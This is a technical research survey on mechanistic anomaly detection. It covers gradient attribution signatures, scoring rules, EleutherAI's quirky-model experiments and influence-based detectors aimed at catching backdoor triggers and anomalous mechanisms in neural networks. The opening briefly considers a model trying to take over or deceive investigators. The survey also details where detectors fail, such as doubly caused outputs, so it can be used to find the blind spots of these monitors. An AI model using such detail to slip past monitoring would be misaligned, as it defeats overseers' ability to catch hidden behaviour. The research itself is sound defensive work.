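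Christiano now describes a way to catch some dangerous outputs without deciding whether their mechanism is normal. With a good enough explanation of a model, one could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated a particular incident. He expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, but it would not rise if the model could also deceive the investigators. To cover that case, he returns to defining what we care about as the cause of what we normally observe, an idea he says is still "far from a complete story".

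## Gradient attributions as a signature of one computation

A detector can also work without an explanation of the model. It can estimate how much each component contributed to an output and compare these estimates, called the attribution signature, with those from trusted inputs. If a trigger makes a classifier label a picture "airplane", the components that detect the trigger should have large attributions on that picture but not on trusted ones.

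Signatures automatically ignore many irrelevant differences. If a component registers the color of the sky but the output doesn't depend on that component, its attribution is 0 whatever the color.

### Estimating every ablation at once

The direct way to measure a component's contribution is to ablate it. Resampling one component at a time, which researchers call activation patching, takes a separate run of the model for each component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects of all these ablations together. If a component's activation is a and its replacement is a′, then

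effect of the replacement ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂f/∂a.

The last factor is the gradient of the output f. The formula holds this gradient constant from a to a′, so it gives a first-order approximation of the effect of an ablation. If the activation is a vector, we sum the products over its components.

A backward pass, which training uses to compute gradients, gives the gradient for every component at once. The method also needs a run on each of the two inputs, so three passes cover the whole model. Nanda estimated that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position of a text of 100 word pieces in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model.

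Nanda meant the estimates to suggest hypotheses, which researchers would then test with more rigorous methods such as causal scrubbing. A detector that uses the estimates as a signature skips that test.

The same formula works for connections between components. A component in a transformer receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so we can change what a later component B receives from an earlier component A without changing what A sends elsewhere. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) multiplies the change in A's output by the gradient with respect to B's input. This gives a much longer signature, since even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, but it also shows which route a contribution took.

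### Comparing signatures

To get a contribution instead of the effect of a removal, we reverse the sign:

attribution = (activation − baseline) × gradient

Johnston and colleagues applied attribution patching to their quirky language models, and believe they were the first to use it for anomaly detection. They attributed the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" to attention heads, using each head's average activation as the baseline, or replacement activation. In another version, they removed the ten main directions in which a head's activation varies, one at a time.

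They then needed a measure of how unusual a signature is. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a signature s is from the mean μ of the trusted signatures, scaled by their covariance matrix Σ:

d(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

For a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several numbers, it also accounts for correlations between them. If the attributions of two heads usually rise together, an input on which one rises and the other falls gets a larger distance.

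The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted signatures around a new signature with the density around its nearest trusted neighbors. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value means the signature is isolated. This method suits trusted signatures that form several separate clusters, because a point between two clusters can be close to the overall mean but far from every real example. In early tests on quirky models, the research group EleutherAI got a slightly higher average AUROC with the local outlier factor (0.849) than with the Mahalanobis distance (0.805).

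### Verdicts on the wing-and-trigger model

In the wing-and-trigger model, f = 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h3), so the gradient is 1 − h3 with respect to h1 and 1 − h1 with respect to h3. On the trusted set, h1 averages 0.5 and h3 is always 0, so the baseline is (0.5, 0).

| Input | (h1, h3) | Gradients | Signature | Distance from trusted mean | Distance to nearest trusted signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
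| No wing, no trigger | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Triggered | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.12 |
| Doubly caused | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The triggered input stands out both by its distance from the mean trusted signature and by its distance from its nearest neighbors. The doubly caused input has exactly the mean trusted signature, (0, 0), so it looks more normal than every trusted input by any distance from the mean. Its distance from its neighbors still reveals it, because no trusted input has a signature near (0, 0). If slight noise spread the trusted signatures about 0.01 apart, the local outlier factor of the doubly caused input would be roughly 50.

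The Mahalanobis distance can fail even on the triggered input. The attribution of h3 never varies on the trusted set, so its variance is 0 and Σ has no inverse. One remedy is to add a small constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the triggered input has a distance of 10, while the trusted inputs have a distance of about 1. Another remedy is to drop every direction in which the trusted data don't vary, as Johnston and colleagues did for a different detector, based on likelihood ratios. Here that would drop h3 and give the triggered input a distance of 0.

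The zeros for the doubly caused input are the exact effects of ablating each component alone, not approximation errors. The formula is exact here because this small model's output is linear in each component separately, and the effect is 0 because the other component is still active.

This creates a problem when an answer has several normal causes. Suppose a third component, h2, detects tails, and any one of the three can produce the answer "airplane". A normal picture with a wing and a tail then has the signature (0, 0, 0), because no single component is necessary, and so does a picture with a wing and a trigger. The neighbor distance would not flag the triggered picture either, since the trusted set now contains many (0, 0, 0) signatures.

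### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient describes only the model's response to small changes around the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises with x until x is 1 and then stays at 1. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so the attribution is 0 even though x is responsible for the whole change. This is called saturation.

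Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, as it should be. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

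We can apply the same formula to the components of the wing-and-trigger model. For the doubly caused input, the line runs from (0.5, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient with respect to h1 falls from 1 to 0 along the way, and the gradient with respect to h3 falls from 0.5 to 0. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.25, which gives

(0.5 × 0.5, 1 × 0.25) = (0.25, 0.25).

The triggered input gets the signature (−0.25, 0.75), and the two trusted signatures stay the same. With 0.01 added to each variance, the Mahalanobis distance is now about 2.5 for the doubly caused input, 7.5 for the triggered one and 1 for the trusted ones. Integrated gradients also distinguish the picture with a wing and a tail from the one with a wing and a trigger, because only the second has a nonzero attribution for h3.

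However, this result depends on the path. If we raise h1 from 0.5 to 1 before raising h3, the wing accounts for the whole increase in the output, and the doubly caused input gets the signature (0.5, 0), the same as a normal airplane. If we raise h3 first, the trigger accounts for the whole increase and the signature is (0, 0.5).

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to variables with equal values and interchangeable roles. That is a good reason to use it, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Such proofs also don't show that the attributions distinguish mechanisms. In fact, Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs get the same attributions, however they compute those outputs.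 Attributions to the input features alone therefore can't show which mechanism a network uses, so a detector needs attributions to the network's internal components.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) extended gradient averaging to connections in language models. Its method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over five blends of the real input and a contrasting one. On several tasks, the connections selected this way reproduced the model's behavior better than those selected with a single gradient.

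### Choices that change the signature

The baseline can determine whether a detector works. If we replace activations with zero instead of the trusted average, the doubly caused input still has the signature (0, 0), but so does a trusted picture with no wing and no trigger, so neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the local outlier factor can separate the two. Integrated gradients can still separate them, because the two inputs produce different outputs and their attributions must add up to different totals.

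An average baseline may be an activation that the model never produces, which is the same drawback Redwood Research found in average ablations. In the small model, h1 is always 0 or 1, so a baseline of 0.5 represents half a wing. Integrated gradients rely on even more of these in-between values.

Where we take the gradient also matters. If a detector took it at a fixed baseline instead of at the current input, the gradients in the small model would always be (1, 0.5). The signature would then be a rescaled copy of the activations, and its Mahalanobis distance would be the same as theirs because that distance corrects for scale. A signature adds information to the activations only through differences in the gradient between inputs.

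The list of components may leave out the important one. EleutherAI looked for connections that switch a quirky model between its correct and faulty answers, and for several datasets it found an influential one between the last two MLP layers. These layers contain no attention heads, so a signature made only of attention heads omits that connection. EleutherAI found it by swapping activations between prompts with normal and anomalous names, which a detector without known anomalies can't do.

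Methods for selecting important components can make this worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which compares entries in a competition to locate such components, reports good results from filtering out components with unstable contributions. This makes sense for describing normal behavior, but a detector has to keep components that look useless on trusted inputs. In the wing-and-trigger model, h3 has an attribution of 0 on every trusted input, so keeping only the components that matter on the trusted set would remove the one that reveals the trigger.

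Another option is to compute attributions to weights. Keenan and colleagues trace an output to trusted examples using gradients with respect to the model's parameters.

### How accurate the estimates are

Syed and colleagues (2023) found that their estimates matched real activation patching only loosely on one task, with an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two reasons why the method misses important components: attention heads saturate, and a component's direct effect on the output can cancel its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by about 11 percent makes the estimate 0.

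The accuracy of gradient estimates depends on the model and the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of models and tasks. For the five components with the largest measured effects in each combination, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of measured effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect.

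They traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, meaning that the gradient changes as the replacement takes effect. A second-order correction estimates this change and adds it to the result. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 18 to 3 percent for GPT-2 on identifying who receives something, but only from 53 to 49 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on recalling facts.

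*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that gradient estimates had no significant correlation with the effects measured by activation patching (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of altered instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

Errors harm a detector less if they are the same on every input. If the estimate for some head is always 0.3 too high, the trusted signatures and the test signature move by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task, and that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80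 percent of the error.

They used these patterns to correct the estimates. Measuring some components exactly and applying their typical error to the rest lowered the error on single prompts by up to 26 percent. Corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on a factual task. The single-prompt improvement is the relevant one for a detector, which scores one input at a time. A correction learned on trusted prompts may also be wrong for a new mechanism, although that could make the anomaly easier to detect.

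Better estimates of single ablations wouldn't solve the problem of double causes. In the wing-and-trigger model, each component's own curvature is 0, so Zhang and Wang's correction leaves the signature at (0, 0). The signature misses the interaction between the components. Moving both to the baseline lowers the output by 0.5, although moving either one alone doesn't change it. Zhang and Wang leave out such interactions because there is one for every pair of components, and a model with 1,000 attention heads has about half a million pairs.

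### How stable they are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much attributions in GPT-2 small vary across many inputs for the same task. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half the mean. When the effect was estimated from a single gradient, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

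Some of this variation is expected. In the wing-and-trigger model, the attribution of h1 is either −0.5 or 0.5 on normal inputs because some pictures have wings and others don't. Its mean is 0, so it would be infinitely unstable by this measure, even though the signatures are clear. The additional variation in the estimates is a more serious concern because it widens the range of normal signatures without adding information about the mechanism, so an anomaly has to be larger to stand out.

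Méloux and colleagues also used EAP-IG to select the most important connections, known as a circuit, from resampled versions of a dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.56, below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one case with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a different way of combining scores and a different kind of replacement lowered the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09.

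A detector doesn't need to select a circuit, so it avoids the instability caused by connections that fall just above or below a threshold. But it must use the same settings for trusted and test inputs. If two reasonable settings flag different inputs, there is no obvious way to decide which describes the normal mechanism.

Attributions do better when researchers judge them by whether they find connections that reproduce a model's behavior. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ranking connections. For circuits of different sizes, they kept the highest-ranked connections, gave the others activations from a contrasting input, and measured how closely the model's behavior matched the original. EAP-IG with blended inputs performed best on average.

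Surprisingly, EAP-IG sometimes did better than exact activation patching. When Qwen-2.5 0.5B had to identify who receives something, the distance from the original behavior was 0.02 for EAP-IG, 0.15 for a single gradient and 0.49 for exact patching. A perfect score is 0, and a random ranking scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. But they also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately and may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

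The choice of baseline made a large difference here too. On the same task in GPT-2, single-gradient rankings scored 0.03 when the replacement activations came from contrasting inputs and 0.29 when they were averages. This comparison favors contrasting inputs because the final test also uses them. The gap is still a concern for detectors, which can't contrast a normal mechanism with an unseen anomalous one and often rely on averages.

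### What a signature leaves out

An attribution measures how much a component contributed, but not what information it carried. The trigger that sets h1 itself to 1 therefore has the same signature as a normal airplane, (0.5, 0), so no distance measure can distinguish them. The per-input gap detects this trigger only because the explanation specifies what h1 represents.

Mueller and colleagues treat these as two separate problems. One part of their benchmark tests methods for finding important connections, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a variable, such as whether to carry a 1 in addition. In the second part, the best method needed researchers to supply the variable and a proposed algorithm. Attributions require neither, which makes them much easier to compute, but they can't replace knowledge of the variable and the algorithm.

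Attributions to connections can sometimes distinguish the wing from the trigger. If the two reach h1 through different connections, a signature with an entry for each connection will show which one was active. But if the trigger acts on an earlier component that normally detects wings, the contribution to h1 will still arrive through the usual connection, and the detector will need attributions from further upstream.

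A signature also doesn't describe how normal behavior should extend to new inputs. Suppose an addition model's inputs in the trusted set range from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. If we give the model 1,000 and 7, the attributions are 995 and 2. The first is far outside the trusted range, so the detector raises a false alarm, even though the description "the model adds its two inputs" still applies. Dividing the attributions by their total would remove the effect of their size, but their proportions would still be unusual, and the detector would then miss a trigger that only amplified the normal components.

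## Experiments comparing attribution signatures with raw activations

EleutherAI compared attribution signatures with raw activations on quirky language models, and the raw activations did better on average. In principle, attribution signatures should identify a mechanism better, because they leave out activity that doesn't affect the output. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a detector can do well on these models by recognizing the kind of name in the prompt.

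### The models and the task

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) introduces twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset has its own faulty rule for Bob. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, he says yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. The nli (natural language inference) dataset asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob only checks whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never".

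EleutherAI trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of all the probes' outputs from those on trusted inputs. The best versions of this detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 when the only names were Alice and Bob. The detector did significantly worse when EleutherAI varied the names, which is surprising because a probe that predicts the answer ought to ignore the name.

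EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. EleutherAI dropped two datasets, on capital cities and book authors, because the model began to overfit before it learned to answer differently for Bob-like names.

The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with truthful answers and four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve new Alice-like and twelve new Bob-like names. Each dataset had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in addition problems. A good detector had to flag prompts with Bob-like names but accept hard questions with unfamiliar Alice-like names. Some detectors compared each test input only with the trusted set. Others could also use the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs.

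### Probe shift and the quantum entropy score

The activations came from the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer adds its output to. The attributions were mostly the attention-head signatures from attribution patching, but a cruder version recorded only the size of the gradient at each head.

For the probe shift method, EleutherAI trained a linear probe on an intermediate layer to predict the model's final answer on trusted inputs. For each attention head before that layer, it then used attribution to estimate how much ablating the head would change the model's output and how much it would change the probe's prediction. The feature is the difference between these two effects. If a head normally affects both in the same way, but on a new input affects only the output, the difference changes even if the output itself stays the same.

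The best detector that used the whole batch relied on the quantum entropy score, which comes from a backdoor defense called SPECTRE. The detector first rescales the activations so that the trusted data has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The length of a rescaled vector h is then its Mahalanobis distance. Next, the detector computes the covariance matrix C of the rescaled test batch. A variance above 1 means that the test inputs vary more in that direction than the trusted ones. The score, as given in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), is

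score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)).

Here ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. If α is 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the direction in which the test batch varies most.

For example, suppose two directions have variances 1 and 5 in the test batch, and α is 4. The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, but their quantum entropy scores are 0.16 and 8.84. Giving more weight to the high-variance direction helps if the anomalies share a mechanism that moves them in the same direction. EleutherAI points out that Bob has only one strategy per dataset, which probably makes the batch more useful than if every anomaly were a different kind.

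### Average results on Mistral

The published averages for attributions and probe shift cover ten datasets, but those for activations cover nine because there are no activation results for the squaring dataset. The last column gives all the averages over the nine shared datasets.

| Features | Score | Test inputs | Published average | Same nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | Singly | 0.871 | 0.871 |
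| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | Singly | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Attributions, best version | Local outlier factor | Singly | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Attributions, worst version | Mahalanobis distance | Singly | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Batch | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Probe shift | Quantum entropy | Batch | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Attributions | Quantum entropy | Batch | 0.840 | 0.831 |
| Gradient size only | Quantum entropy | Batch | 0.688 | 0.680 |

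Among the attribution detectors that judged inputs one at a time, the best and worst used the same features, from ablations along the ten main directions of each head's activations. They differed only in their scoring rule, which mattered much more than the choice between activations and attributions. The low score of 0.661 is therefore weak evidence against attributions themselves. EleutherAI thought more sophisticated scoring might improve attribution-based detection.

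EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently did better than methods that look only at activations.

### Where the averages mislead

The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table compares the best activation and attribution detectors from each setting.

| Dataset | Activations, singly | Attributions, singly | Activations, batch | Attributions, batch |
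|---|---|---|---|---|
| nli | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.814 | 0.960 |
| sciq (science questions) | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.637 | 0.572 |
| sentiment (product reviews) | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.975 | 0.645 |
| Average of the other six | 0.998 | 0.888 | 1.000 | 0.884 |

Activations were almost perfect on six datasets, but on nli they were close to chance when the detector judged inputs one at a time. Attributions did far better there. Using both together didn't combine their strengths. With the Mahalanobis distance, attributions alone scored 0.908 on nli, but only 0.468 when combined with activations.

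The sciq dataset was seriously flawed because more than 95 percent of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 95 percent of those in the test set were "false". Normal test inputs therefore mostly produced "false", which was rare in the trusted set. When Bob's rule gave the wrong answer, it was usually "true", as in the trusted set. A detector that is sensitive to the answer will then score Bob's prompts as more normal than Alice's. This probably explains why the best attribution detector scored only 0.374 on the sciq questions where the two rules disagree, and why one probe-shift detector scored 0.079, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

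That explanation does not apply to the sentiment dataset. Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and most methods had trouble detecting when the model did this. Using the whole batch raised the activation detector's score from 0.687 to 0.975, but the attribution detector's score stayed at 0.645.

EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such images. Detection using attributions varied greatly by layer for the standard classifier and was slightly better than chance for the resistant one. The experiment was exploratory, and EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could also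 fool the detectors.

### A second model and revised averages

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, out of the early experiments to check the methods on it later. Johnston and colleagues report results for both models in their 2025 workshop paper.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
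| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with the batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On Mistral, attributions now do slightly better than activations when the detector scores inputs one at a time, mainly because the Mahalanobis score for activations fell from 0.871 to 0.816. The detailed results for that detector come from a single layer instead of all layers combined, which may explain the drop. Whether attributions or activations do better on Mistral therefore seems to depend on how one combines the layers. Activations remain ahead on Llama.

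Llama's averages are lower because most detectors were close to chance on the datasets that don't involve arithmetic. On some of these datasets, Llama didn't learn to behave differently for Bob-like names, which partly explains the poor detection. But it did learn to on the population and sentiment datasets, and detection was poor there too. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect.

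More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and normalizing flows, which transform activations into a simpler distribution. At best, both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. EleutherAI then gave the research a lower priority.

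Attributions seem to carry some information that activations don't. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of two activation detectors, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other the local outlier factor, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the Mahalanobis activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues also found several cases in which activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

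Keenan and colleagues ran the only later test on a quirky model. Their influence method scored 1.0 on addition, but the test used only the names Alice and Bob and did not change the difficulty.

### Detecting the mechanism or the name

In these experiments, an input counts as anomalous if its prompt contains a Bob-like name, regardless of what the model does with the question. A detector that recognizes only the kind of name would therefore get a perfect score. The varied names stop a detector from just flagging unfamiliar ones, but the model has to distinguish the two groups to switch rules, so the distinction will show up in its activations.

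A small model shows why this matters. Suppose a quirky model always computes both the true answer A and Bob's answer B, then uses a switch s to choose between them:

f = (1 − s) × A + s × B.

The switch is 0 for Alice-like names and 1 for Bob-like names. A and B each equal 1 in half of the trusted set, so the baseline for (A, B, s) is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Multiplying each component's distance from its baseline by its gradient gives the signatures below. In the last row, the switch still depends on the name, but the model always outputs A.

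| Case | Activations (A, B, s) | Output | Attribution signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, both answers are 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Bob, both answers are 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Bob, only the true answer is 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, −0.5, −1) |
| Bob, but the model ignores the name | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The activations are the same in the second and fourth rows, although the model uses Bob's answer in one and the true answer in the other. An activation detector would flag both. The signature changes only when the model uses Bob's answer, even if the two answers agree. EleutherAI also raised the possibility that a model might compute both answers and choose at the end, and expected interventions to reveal the difference even if the activations didn't.

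Some evidence suggests that real quirky models work like this. Mallen and colleagues found that a probe could read the true answer from the last layer almost as well in Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867), so the model still represents the truth when it gives Bob's answer. This doesn't show that it also computes Bob's answer in Alice's prompts.

The modular addition dataset comes close to the case in which the model ignores the name. Johnston and colleagues list it among the datasets on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behavior. Yet an activation detector scored 0.999, compared with 0.885 for an attribution detector with the same scoring rule. The activation detector apparently responded to a difference between the prompts that had little effect on the answers. The attribution detector's score is still high, so the attributions may also have depended on the name.

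Llama also failed to learn quirky behavior on the hemisphere dataset, but there the same activation detector scored only 0.583, so different names don't always produce activations that a detector can separate.

In the follow-up post, EleutherAI measured how differently the model represented Alice's and Bob's prompts, using the squared distance between their average activations relative to the total variance. This measure predicted the activation detector's success very well, but it was only weakly related to how different the model's outputs were (R² = 0.09).

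Attribution detectors can also respond to the name in a prompt. On the population dataset, attributions in the first layer already varied far more for Bob's prompts than for Alice's. EleutherAI suggests that ablating heads this early may erase the name. If so, the attributions are correct, because the name does affect the answer, but they give the detector no information about the faulty rule.

### Controls that would tell them apart

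Questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer control for differences in output. The activation detector that scored Mistral's inputs one at a time averaged 0.866 on these questions and 0.856 on the others, and the best attribution detector averaged 0.846 and 0.839. Both detectors could therefore distinguish Bob from Alice even when their answers matched. But the names still differ on these questions, so this control can't separate the effect of the name from that of the mechanism.

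Researchers could instead train a model to distinguish the two groups of names for a harmless purpose, such as ending its reply with a different greeting, while still answering every question truthfully. A detector that examines the yes-or-no answer and flags Bob's prompts would then be responding to context. Once deployed, it might flag any harmless new kind of user.

Another test could use the existing models. Llama in particular tends to give the true answer some weight even in Bob's prompts. On questions where the rules disagree, researchers could compare the Bob prompts where the model gives the true answer with those where it gives Bob's. Both sets use names from the same group, so a detector that tracks the mechanism should give higher scores to the prompts with Bob's answer, while one that tracks only the name should not. The comparison would need to account for difficulty, since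 the model may follow Bob's rule more often on some questions.

A more direct test would change the mechanism but keep the prompt the same, using EleutherAI's swaps of activations between Alice and Bob prompts. If a swap late in the network makes the model give Alice's answer to a Bob prompt, a detector that tracks mechanisms should stop flagging the input, even though the earlier layers still contain Bob's name.

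## Tracing an output to trusted examples through the model's parameters

Another way to compare two outputs is to change the model's parameters slightly and see whether both outputs change. If a classifier recognizes two airplanes by their wings, changing the weights that detect wings should affect its confidence about both. An answer that comes from a trigger should depend on different weights. Keenan and colleagues used this idea to build a detector that flags an output if the model's confidence in it doesn't vary together with its confidence on any trusted example as the parameters change. The detector works without an explanation of the model or a list of its components.

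### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Let ℓ(z; w) be the loss on an example z when the parameters are w, and suppose that training found the parameters w\* with the lowest total loss. If z counts slightly more, this minimum moves, and the loss on another example z′ changes at the rate

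influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around w\*. A negative influence means that giving z more weight reduces the loss on z′.

The formula requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. A neural network's parameters can move in many directions without changing the loss, so H has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Even then, the result may not predict the effect of retraining the network without z. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets influence as how strongly the trained model responds to extra weight on an example. This measure is enough for a detector, which doesn't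 have to predict the effect of retraining.

### Jittering the parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering many parameter settings around w\* instead of one. They draw these settings from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−β × total loss − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖²),

which favors settings that have a low loss and lie close to the trained parameters. A larger β penalizes high losses more, and a larger γ keeps the settings closer to w\*.

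Giving z more weight makes settings with a high loss on z less likely. If those settings also have a high loss on z′, the average loss on z′ falls. The average changes at a rate proportional to

−Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)),

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled settings. To measure influence, one can therefore jitter the parameters and check whether the two losses rise and fall together. The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small steps that lower the loss, pulls the parameters back toward w\* and adds random noise at each step.

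Kreer and colleagues tested whether these covariances predict the results of retraining image classifiers on random subsets of their training data. The predictions were about as good as those of EK-FAC, a leading approximation based on the Hessian. They were worse for a small language model, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling its parameters.

### The detection procedure

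Keenan and colleagues use trusted examples in place of training data, and the model's own answers in place of correct ones. The procedure is:

1. Label every trusted and test input with the model's own prediction. The loss then measures how far a change in the parameters weakens the model's confidence in the answer it originally gave.
2. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the sampler, and a reference set for comparison.
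3. Starting from the trained parameters, draw a series of nearby settings.
4. At each setting, record the loss on every reference and test input. The resulting list of losses for one input is its loss trace.
5. Correlate each test input's trace with every reference trace.
6. Combine these correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

They use correlation rather than covariance because anomalous inputs often have losses that vary a lot, which can produce a large covariance even when the traces are only weakly related. A detector can average the correlations over all reference inputs. For image classifiers, it can instead average them within each class and take the highest average, since an image of an airplane only has to resemble other airplanes. A third version replaces correlation with concordance correlation, which also penalizes differences in the mean and variance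 of the two traces.

If the whole test batch is available, the detector can also correlate test inputs with each other. It maps all the inputs so that correlated ones are close together, then scores each test input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs. This helps when many anomalies share a mechanism, because they form their own cluster.

### Verdicts on the wing-and-trigger model

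To apply this to the wing-and-trigger model, we can give each route a weight, so that h1 = w1 × a and h3 = w3 × t. Both weights are 1 after training. Jittering changes them to 1 + δ1 and 1 + δ3, where δ1 and δ3 are independent and symmetric around 0. The output is now

f = 1 − (1 − w1 × a)(1 − w3 × t).

| Input | Output after jittering | Part that varies | Correlation with a normal airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
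| No wing, no trigger | 0 | None | Undefined |
| Normal | 1 + δ1 | δ1 | 1 |
| Triggered | 1 + δ3 | δ3 | 0 |
| Doubly caused | 1 − δ1δ3 | −δ1δ3 | 0 |

The table tracks the output f, but a loss of 1 − f would give the same correlations because it only reverses every sign. The covariance of δ1 and −δ1δ3 is −E[δ1²] × E[δ3], which is 0 because δ3 averages 0. So influence identifies the input whose answer has two causes, which the per-input gap misses. Small changes to the wing's weight don't affect the answer as long as the trigger also produces it.

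Influence can also separate harmless double causes from suspicious ones. If the model has a third route for tails, with its own change δ2, the output for a picture with a wing and a tail varies as −δ1δ2. This variation has a correlation of 1 with that of other trusted pictures that have both features, and 0 with that of a picture that has a wing and a trigger. A single-gradient signature and the gradient in the classical influence formula are all zeros for both kinds of picture. Jittering distinguishes them because it moves several weights at once.

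These results depend on the loss. With a squared error, (1 − f)², and normally distributed changes, the doubly caused input has a correlation of 0.5 with a normal airplane. Keenan and colleagues use the negative log probability of the model's answer, which is close to 1 − f when the model is confident.

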